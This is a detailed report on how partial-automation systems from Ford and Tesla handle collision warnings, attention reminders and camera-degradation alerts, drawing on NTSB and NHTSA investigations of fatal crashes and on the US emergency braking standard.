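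The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She got one attention reminder, 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later the system recorded her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded her looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

In a picture taken by the same camera two seconds before impact, however, she was holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and had a man look directly at a phone there. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The camera could follow his eyes, but the phone was mostly outside its view.

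Phone records show that she was not calling or texting at the time of the crash, but they would not show whether she was using an app. With a clear view, she would have had about five seconds to see the Elantra at her speed and nearly eight at the speed limit, but a car ahead of her had just swerved around it and could have blocked her view.

The Ford's combined radar and camera data for the last two seconds show how late it detected the Elantra:

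| Seconds before impact | Detection recorded | Collision warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | None |
| 0 | Stationary vehicle at the point of impact | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the car that had swerved. When the system finally detected the Elantra, it gave the detection a confidence of zero on a scale from 0 to 5.

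### Which functions were inhibited, and which failed

Ford deliberately inhibited only the cruise control. The collision warning and emergency braking were switched on. According to Ford's manual, both can detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, although they may perform worse at night.

| Function | Ford's rule for a stopped vehicle above the cut-off | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
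| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | No response | Did not slow the car | Did not slow the car |
| Forward collision warning | May warn, with no fixed confidence level | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Automatic emergency braking | May brake, but only at confidence level 5 | Not requested | Not requested |

There is no evidence that a hazard alert sounded in time to help in either crash. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning, but the car did not record whether the driver got it. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact would have been useless anyway, because the car covers only about 6 metres in that time at 72 mph. In San Antonio, the only part of the car that could have recorded a collision warning stored nothing about the crash. The NTSB writes that the warning began to engage "only in the Philadelphia crash", but without data from San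 Antonio, it cannot rule out that a warning began there too.

In Philadelphia, the car probably would not have slowed much even if Ford had not inhibited the cruise control. Cruise control braking at 3 m/s² from the moment the system detected the Elantra would have reduced the impact speed by less than 3 mph, and emergency braking from that moment would have reduced it by less than 9 mph. The radar may have picked up the Elantra earlier without the software selecting it, but the data would not show this because they cover only the last two seconds and include only the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead.

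The inhibition might have mattered more in San Antonio, where the road was straight and no other vehicle seems to have hidden the Honda. But because data are missing, nobody can tell whether the sensors detected the Honda. If they did not, the cruise control would not have responded even without the inhibition.

Even late emergency braking could have helped a great deal. The NTSB calculated that full braking from 146 feet, about 1.3 seconds before impact, would slow a car from 74 mph to about 39 mph at impact. According to crash research the NTSB cites, that reduction lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

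The NTSB thinks the late detection in Philadelphia came from radar alone, since the camera had detected no threat. A manufacturer may not want a car to make an emergency stop based on radar alone, because radar often produces false detections of fixed objects. Requiring the camera to confirm the detection makes phantom braking less likely, but the car may then fail to brake for a real obstacle that the camera doesn't recognise.

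The Mach-E had performed well in tests by three safety organisations, including tests with a stopped vehicle. But the fastest of those tests was at about 50 mph, so the results did not mean the car could stop for an obstacle at 75 mph.

### Why an attention reminder cannot replace a hazard alert

An attention reminder gives no information about the road. At a steady 75 mph, the first reminder in San Antonio came about 970 metres from the Honda, too far for the driver to see it clearly, and the second came about 270 metres away, with the Honda in plain view. The data show no difference between the two reminders, although only the second came when there was something to avoid.

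The second reminder left the driver eight seconds, which was enough time to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at about 1 g can stop from that speed if alerted 3.3 seconds before impact. But the reminder gave him no reason to think that looking at the road mattered more this time than the last.

A brief glance is also a poor way to find a rare hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. The base-rate problem therefore affects people as well as detectors, because people who rarely see a hazard are less likely to notice one. A reminder gets the driver to look up but, unlike a hazard alert, doesn't indicate that a hazard is likely.

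Frequent reminders may also teach drivers that a quick glance is enough. In another study that the NTSB cites, drivers using partial automation got a first reminder to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about 31 times per 100 miles. The GM telematics study found about one imminent collision alert per 100 miles. The systems differed, but most reminders must come when there is nothing ahead to avoid, so they are a poor indication of danger on the road even though they are correct about the driver's behaviour.

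A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could reset Ford's timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then back at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere without getting a reminder.

Stricter monitoring would close some of this gap. Euro NCAP's protocol calls for an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen were each shorter than three seconds. The ten-second rule might have triggered an alert, but the data do not show whether he reset the count by looking at the road for two seconds at a time between the two reminders. Even then, he would have got another reminder to look up, with no information about the Honda.

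In Philadelphia, the monitoring system did not give another reminder because it had classified the driver as attentive. A hazard alert would not have depended on that classification, but the car would have had to detect the Elantra sooner to give one in time. Even then, the alert might not have been enough for a driver who had drunk that much. Attention reminders are still useful when the sensors miss a hazard, because then only the driver can find it, but they do not make up for the missing hazard alert.

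### How the NTSB judged Ford's design

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It also found that the crash was partly due to the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the car's automation, including its emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda.

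In Philadelphia, the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly together with cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It again cited overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB did not include the late detection of the Elantra among the causes or contributing factors, even though the evidence for it is much better than the evidence about what the car detected in San Antonio.

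The NTSB found that brief glances could reset the timer in Ford's driver monitoring, that the system did not account for repeated short distractions, and that it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. But the agency considered Ford's combination of a camera and a steering-wheel sensor better than systems that rely on the steering wheel alone. Consumer Reports and the IIHS had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

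In another finding, the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was operating, reasoning that this removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. The setting returns to "on" the next time the car starts. Emergency braking was on in both crashes but did not respond, so a ban on switching it off would not have changed either outcome.

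In the same finding, the NTSB criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, and for letting BlueCruise work without the speed-limiting function, which itself allowed drivers to go up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB concluded that the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia at 45 mph. That speed would also have been below the cruise control's cut-off.

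The NTSB made six new recommendations:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.
- NHTSA should require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of crashes that it must report.
- NHTSA should require those cars to record more data, including the alerts that drivers get.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away and phones held in front of the road.
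- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding more strictly.

The recommendations do not include having Ford remove the cruise control's cut-off or tell drivers about it. The guideline on maximum speeds comes closest. A regulator could use it to argue that a car should not offer hands-free driving at speeds where its cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles and its emergency braking probably won't either. That could limit BlueCruise to about 60 mph on roads where other traffic travels at 70, which would create other risks and make many drivers stop using it.

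When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology." Ford's representatives had defended the design during the investigation, saying that its algorithms balanced the risk of false detections and unnecessary braking, and that Ford believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. If other manufacturers do make the same choice, their drivers face the same gap in protection.

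In both the San Antonio and Tempe investigations, the NTSB named the inattentive driver in the probable cause, accepted false alarms as a genuine concern and made no finding against the suppression itself. It counted the car's failure to detect and respond as a contributing factor in San Antonio, but did not include the software's failures among the contributing factors in Tempe.

### NHTSA's defect investigation

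NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024, after learning of the two fatal crashes. On 17 January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

NHTSA also looked at other Fords and Lincolns with similar systems, about 2.54 million vehicles in all. Across this larger group, it found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Six of the crashes were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. They were the two fatal crashes, two others involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involving other models with Ford's hands-on system.

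The 2,004 reports amount to about one for every 1,270 vehicles, but complaints are no better a measure of this problem than of phantom braking, and NHTSA did not say how many concerned stopped or slow vehicles. The figures also do not show how much phantom braking Ford's cut-off prevents, which a fair judgment of the design would require.

The crash count may also be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its cars did not transmit the data needed to identify such crashes automatically. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA. Tesla reported 2,439, and learned of most of them from data its cars transmitted. The NTSB doubted that differences between the systems could explain such a large gap.

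In January 2025, NHTSA concluded that difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions and in several similar near misses. It planned to test vehicles, review more technical information and evaluate whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. It had not yet found a defect, and the NTSB's March 2026 report gives no outcome for the investigation.

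## Tesla: how often to remind the driver, and when to admit the cameras cannot see

Tesla has had to decide how long a driver may ignore the steering wheel or the road before the car gives an attention reminder, and when the car should warn the driver that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras. Tesla deliberately allowed long gaps between its early reminders. In some crashes, the visibility warning came late or not at all. The published evidence suggests this was mainly because the software failed to detect the problem, but Tesla also chose to make that warning quieter.

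### How Autopilot checked for attention

Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering (Autosteer). Early versions used torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, to gauge attention. The weight of resting hands was enough for the system to detect, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida.

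If the car detected no torque for long enough, it went through these steps:

1. A message on the instrument panel told the driver to hold the wheel.
2. A chime sounded.
3. A second, louder chime sounded.
4. A final message told the driver that the car would keep its speed only with hands on the wheel.
5. The car slowed to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights.

A touch on the wheel ended the sequence, and in the version on the Williston car a driver could reset it this way any number of times. Tesla changed the timing in September 2016, four months after the crash:

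| Speed | Hands-off time before the first message, version 7.1 (the Williston car) | The same, version 8, on roads Tesla classed as "preferred" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 8 mph | No limit, except on some curves | No limit |
| 8 to 45 mph | No limit, except on some curves | 10 minutes |
| Above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes, later when following another vehicle | 2 minutes, or 3 when following another vehicle |

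Version 8 also penalized drivers who got three warnings by switching Autosteer off for an hour or until they restarted the car. The gaps between warnings were still minutes long, though, while a European rule due in 2018 set the first warning at 15 seconds.

### Williston: seven reminders in 37 minutes

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph as the truck turned left across the highway. The car passed under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The weather was clear, and the NTSB found that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash, but the Tesla's driver never braked or steered.

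The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Tesla had not designed its sensors and software to identify a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA found that no manufacturer it contacted had designed emergency braking for such collisions in cars up to model year 2016. Tesla had no alert to suppress, so only an attention reminder could have prompted the driver to look up.

The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. The longest hands-off period between alerts was nearly six minutes. The car displayed the first message seven times and escalated to the first chime six times, but never to the second.

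The driver received seven messages and touched the wheel seven times, which suggests that he responded to every reminder, holding the wheel for three or four seconds each time and then letting go. By Autopilot's measure, he complied fully. The cry-wolf effect would not explain why the reminders failed, because he was still responding to them. The problem was that they prompted him to hold the wheel when he needed to be watching the road.

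The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. This restarted the hands-off timer, even though he did not have to touch the wheel to change the speed. The car then travelled about 2.3 miles with no recorded input from him.

Version 8's two-minute limit would not have expired before the crash if the speed change had restarted the timer in the same way. The new penalty might have done more to prevent the crash. A driver who needed seven reminders in one trip could have lost Autosteer well before the crash, although he might have touched the wheel more often to keep it.

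### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB concluded that steering torque was a poor measure of attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It found that how Autopilot monitored the driver and responded was ineffective at keeping him engaged.

In recommendation H-17-42, the NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to develop better ways to sense how engaged drivers are and to alert them when they are not engaged enough. It included the other manufacturers because several of them also relied on steering torque. The recommendation sets no maximum hands-off time and does not require a camera. More frequent reminders alone would not have satisfied it, because a driver like the one in Williston could have answered them by briefly touching the wheel more often.

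A companion recommendation was that the same companies restrict partial automation to the conditions they had designed it for. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The driver had used it on two roads without limited access, and the car did not prevent this. Even after version 8, Autopilot worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

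The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design permitted "prolonged disengagement from the driving task". That comes close to naming the gaps between reminders as part of the cause. Two years later, the agency did not come as close to naming Uber's one-second wait as part of the cause.

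### Eye tracking, cost and too much beeping

In May 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla engineers had repeatedly discussed adding sensors to check whether drivers were looking at the road or holding the wheel. Executives, including chief executive Elon Musk, rejected the ideas. Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost* quotes the newspaper's unnamed sources, who cited the cost, doubts that the technology worked, and a worry that overly sensitive sensors would annoy drivers by beeping too often.

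Musk called the report false. He wrote that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost, according to Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018). A Tesla spokesperson said the company had explored many technologies and chosen the torque sensor with visual and audible alerts. The spokesperson added that the Autopilot team makes decisions based on safety and "the best customer experience, not for any other reason".

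Musk's denial concerned cost, not the alleged worry about beeping, and a company that weighs customer experience could well count needless beeps against a sensor. The two remaining explanations, ineffectiveness and beeping, also overlap. One doubt about eye tracking was whether it would work for drivers of different heights. A camera that misread tall or short drivers would be ineffective, in part because it would beep at people who were already watching the road.

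If the account is right, Tesla made the trade-off at an earlier stage than Uber did. It avoided false reminders by leaving out the sensor that would have produced them, but it also lost the correct ones. Cadillac was already selling a car with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and face, so the technology was good enough for one manufacturer to put on the road, though this doesn't show how often the Cadillac gave false reminders.

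Tesla's account of another fatal crash, in March 2018, shows that an attention reminder may have little to do with the hazard that follows. According to the company's statement, as quoted by Jalopnik, the driver of a Model X had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, though Engadget describes him as ignoring warnings ahead of the crash. His hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash.

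Musk blamed complacency, telling analysts that serious Autopilot crashes almost always involved experienced users who had grown too used to the system. His explanation fits the laboratory research on reliable automation.

### The 2023 recall

Tesla later began monitoring drivers with a camera in the cabin as well. Regulators still found its reminders too weak.

NHTSA started investigating Autopilot in August 2021, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and concentrated on 322 of them, AARP reported. From October 2023, agency staff met Tesla repeatedly to discuss their concerns. Tesla disagreed with their analysis but agreed on 5 December to a voluntary recall, Digital Dealer reported.

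The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. According to the formal description of the defect, the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep supervising. NHTSA closed its investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars. It concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

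At the same time, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Cars with the update had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency had also tested cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered in the updated ones, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

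The covered-camera test suggests that any earlier reminders in the update depended on the camera, and that a driver could restore the old timing by covering it. The crash count is weaker evidence because it comes without the number of miles that updated cars had driven on Autopilot. Twenty crashes could mean a higher rate than before or a much lower one.

NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of doing as little as it could get away with.

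By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a workshop visit could reach such a large share of cars. But the figure counts software installations, so it doesn't show whether drivers watch the road more than they did before the update.

### Fewer reminders in Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is more capable than Autopilot and also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Both systems are partial automation, and Tesla officially requires FSD drivers to be fully attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

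In August 2025, however, Musk wrote that an FSD update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". In December a driver who had been on the phone for an extended period asked him whether version 14.2.1 allowed texting at the wheel. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, lists both posts among public statements that Tesla must confirm or correct.

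The posts indicate that Tesla relaxed the reminders in at least some traffic, but not by how much. Their implied justification is that inattention is less dangerous in simple traffic. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain why it made each change to how FSD keeps drivers ready to intervene in poor visibility, and to provide the supporting studies.

Fewer reminders are defensible if a camera can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A torque sensor cannot distinguish an attentive driver with no hands on the wheel from an inattentive one. For the attentive driver, a reminder to hold the wheel is a nuisance alert, and dropping it does little harm. This does not apply to texting, because a driver reading a phone is not watching the road and withholding the reminder would suppress a true alert.

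Musk's condition about traffic would also be difficult to apply, because the software would have to recognise when the surroundings are safe enough for the driver to look away, using the same cameras that the driver is supposed to back up. In Williston, Autopilot had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds before the crash, so by that measure the traffic was as simple as it could be.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois urged the US transport secretary to act on drivers who sleep at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that he cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers wear hats or sunglasses to defeat it.

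The videos are poor evidence of how often drivers fall asleep at the wheel. People tend to post unusual things, some scenes may have been staged, and nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed. The videos are better evidence of how well the monitoring works. A sleeping driver should be among the easiest cases to detect, since their eyes are shut for much longer than a glance at a phone lasts. If even a few of the videos are genuine, either the reminders did not wake the driver quickly or the system did not detect that the driver was asleep.

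Tesla's publicity may also weaken its reminders. The NHTSA letter also lists a video, shared by Musk, in which a driver with FSD engaged makes an espresso, leans the seat back out of reach of the wheel and talks about taking a nap. A driver who has seen the company's chief executive promote this has some reason to treat reminders as a formality.

### How a car detects that its cameras are impaired

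FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

This alert is about the car's ability to see, rather than a hazard or the driver's attention, so it can be useful long before an obstacle appears.

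In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence value at which each alert appears, for examples from the data used to train the software, and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These questions suggest a trained detector with a threshold, which Tesla would have to set somewhere between alerting drivers at every sunset and alerting them only when the picture is nearly useless.

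Camera-based systems also have trouble detecting when part of an image is unusable. If low sun washes out part of the picture, a stopped car there may look the same as empty road. The software then has to detect that information is missing, which is harder than recognising a car.

When the alert about poor visibility fails, the collision warning can fail too. A collision warning needs the cameras to detect the vehicle ahead, and in poor visibility they may not. The driver then gets neither warning. While reviewing Tesla's answers, NHTSA found crashes in which the visibility alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

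Drivers can often see fog for themselves, so an alert that only announces fog would be a nuisance. But they cannot tell from the fog how well the cameras are working. Similarly, a driver with the sun visor down may see the road tolerably well and not realize that the sun is dazzling a camera and that they need to intervene.

The alert must also come early. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. If dust limits the view to 100 metres, the car will hit a stationary vehicle even if the alert comes the moment that vehicle becomes visible. To be useful, the alert has to come as visibility falls, while the driver can still slow down.

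### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) on 17 October, after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, and the agency described the problem broadly, as the system's engineering controls failing to react properly to reduced visibility.

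On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. By then the agency had narrowed the alleged defect to the system's failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency did not say how many seconds "immediately" meant, so the warning time can't be compared with the fifth of a second that Uber's operator had in Tempe. In its July letter, the agency asked Tesla for the time between the last alert and each crash.

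Tesla submitted its report of the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it would probably not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

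Tesla has also claimed that a different technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a companion to the upgrade notice with the same title, traces the claim to an April 2025 earnings call. Better processing could plausibly recover detail from an image taken in strong sunlight, but it is less likely to help with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

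Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, and people driving without any automation also crash in fog. The true count may be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. It has also listed six more recent incidents to analyse.

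Even when its cameras are unimpaired, a car may fail to warn of its own mistakes, because software that misreads a traffic light, for example, has detected no error to warn about. In a separate investigation of FSD, NHTSA is examining reports of cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave them no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla has responded to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

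### The missing chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks in its July 2026 letter what led to the decision and whether Tesla studied its effect on safety.

Tesla deliberately removed the sound from its low-visibility alert but kept the message on the screen, so the alert was only partly suppressed. A driver who is watching the road might notice the yellow message, but one who is looking at a phone probably won't, and that driver has the most to gain from the alert. Tesla's two decisions compound each other, because a driver who gets fewer reminders to look up is more likely to need a sound to notice the alert.

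Tesla may have had a good reason, such as wanting the quiet cautionary stage that Campbell and colleagues recommend for collision warnings, or finding that the chime went off too often. But NHTSA's letter gives neither Tesla's reason nor the rate of false alerts. The design would be easier to defend if a louder alert followed when visibility became dangerous.

The change did not cause the one known death, because that crash happened earlier, in November 2023. It is unclear whether the change played a part in any of the later crashes, or whether it belonged to the update that Tesla began developing in June 2024. If it was part of that update, the update might have improved the system's detection of poor visibility while making it worse at alerting the driver.

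### Withheld, or never detected?

Uber's one-second wait was deliberate, but none of the published documents shows that Tesla's software detected degraded visibility before any of the nine crashes and deliberately withheld the alert. Where no alert came because the system had not recognised the glare or dust, the failure was in detection.

The late alerts are harder to classify. The software may have recognised the problem only at the last moment, it may have had weak evidence earlier that fell below the alert threshold, or it may have recognised the problem and then waited for confirmation. In the second case, Tesla's choice of threshold would have contributed to the delay. The third case would closely resemble Uber's design.

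NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise that a camera's view is obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A long first interval would point to poor detection or a strict threshold, while a long second interval would point to a built-in wait. The agency also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away or turn them off.

NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections, and the phantom braking or slowing they cause, in poor visibility. For each change, Tesla must report whether the system then missed more real hazards. If Tesla reduced needless slowing by making the software less sensitive, it may also have weakened the response to real obstacles, but NHTSA has not yet found that it did.

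NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, though it could ask for more time. In the July letter, NHTSA still described the defect as "alleged". The public may not learn much from the reply, because when the agency upgraded the case, nearly all of the 55 documents on its investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

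## What regulators require of warnings

Car safety rules are far more detailed about when a car must warn the driver than about how many false warnings it may give. The US standard for automatic emergency braking includes two tests for needless braking but none for needless alerts. UN and European rules limit how long a driver may look away before the car reacts, but mostly leave the rate of false reminders to the manufacturer.

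### The US standard for emergency braking

NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. All new cars and light trucks must have collision warning and automatic emergency braking that comply by 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets these speeds:

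| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car must warn and brake | 6 to 90 mph | 6 to 45 mph |
| Track tests in which the car brakes alone | Up to 50 mph | Up to 40 mph |
| Track tests in which the driver also brakes | Up to 62 mph | – |

In the track tests, the car must not touch the target. Above the tested speeds, it must still warn and brake, but NHTSA's standard doesn't specify how early or how hard. NHTSA set no tests for higher speeds because its test equipment can't be driven that fast or survive a collision at that speed.

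NHTSA argued that even late braking is useful. In its example, a car travelling at 90 mph starts braking at 0.7 g when it is 37 metres from a stopped vehicle, the distance at which a car would need to start braking to pass the 50 mph test. Braking reduces the impact speed to 74 mph and the risk of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%. A warning given at the same moment would come too late to help, since the car covers 37 metres in 0.9 seconds.

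The standard is much more exact about the form of the warning, which must combine a sound with a steady red symbol close to the driver's line of sight. Manufacturers wanted to keep their own designs, and IIHS pointed out that existing warnings already reduced crashes despite their differences. NHTSA replied that the six cars it tested in 2023 had six different visual warnings, and that in a Consumer Reports survey only 48% of owners of cars with collision warning said they understood how it worked. Some drivers who saw the word "BRAKE" on the dashboard thought the car was doing the braking.

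Manufacturers also disagreed with NHTSA about warnings at low speed. Bosch and Volkswagen wanted the requirement to start at 30 km/h (19 mph). Bosch argued that below that speed the car can avoid a collision by braking alone, even after it is too late to steer, so the driver doesn't need to react. Volkswagen added that low-speed warnings could produce many false positives. NHTSA kept the minimum speed at 6 mph, mainly to protect pedestrians.

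### Two tests for false braking

Both false-activation tests use something harmless that a sensor could mistake for an obstacle. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over a hole. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The car fails if it brakes by more than a set amount. NHTSA's consumer rating programme also uses the plate, at 50 mph, and fails a car whose deceleration reaches 0.25 g, according to the *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024).

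These tests can catch a car that brakes for every metal plate, but they are poor at catching one that brakes only occasionally. A car that brakes wrongly at one plate in 50 would pass a single run 98% of the time and five runs in a row 90% of the time. A driver who crossed one plate on each of 250 working days would experience false braking about five times a year.

Real systems can be this inconsistent, although the example here is a failure to brake rather than a false stop. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, a BMW iX approached a stopped target at 50 km/h five times under the same conditions. It avoided the target four times and hit it at 49 km/h once.

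The tests also leave out most of the situations that cause trouble on real roads, such as overpasses, signs on bends and low sun. Because the tests measure only braking, a car could sound a false collision warning at the plate and still pass.

As alternatives to the two track tests, NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document their development process or to store data from the cars. Stored data could reveal rare false stops that no track test would find, but the final standard relies on the two tests.

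### Limits on switching it off

The standard bans any control whose only purpose is to turn the emergency braking system off. NHTSA treats collision warning as part of that system, so the ban appears to cover the warning too.

A car may still disable the system as a side effect of another function. For example, a towing mode may turn it off because hard braking could make a trailer without brakes jackknife. A light must then show the driver that the system is off, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts, unless the car is in a low-range four-wheel-drive mode. Police cars are allowed to have an off switch.

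Several manufacturers asked for a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking, to prevent customer dissatisfaction. The car dealers' association cited a survey in which only 59% of owners were satisfied with their emergency braking, and said false activations were a major source of complaints. In Europe, UN Regulation 152 lets drivers turn the system off with at least two deliberate actions, and the system comes back on the next time the car is started.

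NHTSA answered that an off switch would reduce the safety benefit and that manufacturers should fix false braking through better engineering. Since most US drivers already leave collision warning and emergency braking on, banning the switch would change little for them. It would matter most to owners whose cars often brake without cause, because turning the system off is their only immediate remedy.

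### Would the standard cause more false braking?

Manufacturers objected mainly to the combination of high test speeds and a ban on any contact. At higher speeds, a car must start braking further away to stop in time. Honda argued that this would increase false braking, because sensors locate and identify distant objects less reliably. The same problem was the reason for Ford's cruise control cut-off.

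Early braking can also start while the driver still has time to steer around the obstacle. A car going 50 mph and braking at 0.7 g needs about 37 metres to stop, but a driver who swerves two metres sideways at 5 m/s² needs only about 20 metres. Between those distances, a driver who has seen the obstacle and means to steer around it may find that the car brakes first, which is a nuisance to that driver even though the danger is real.

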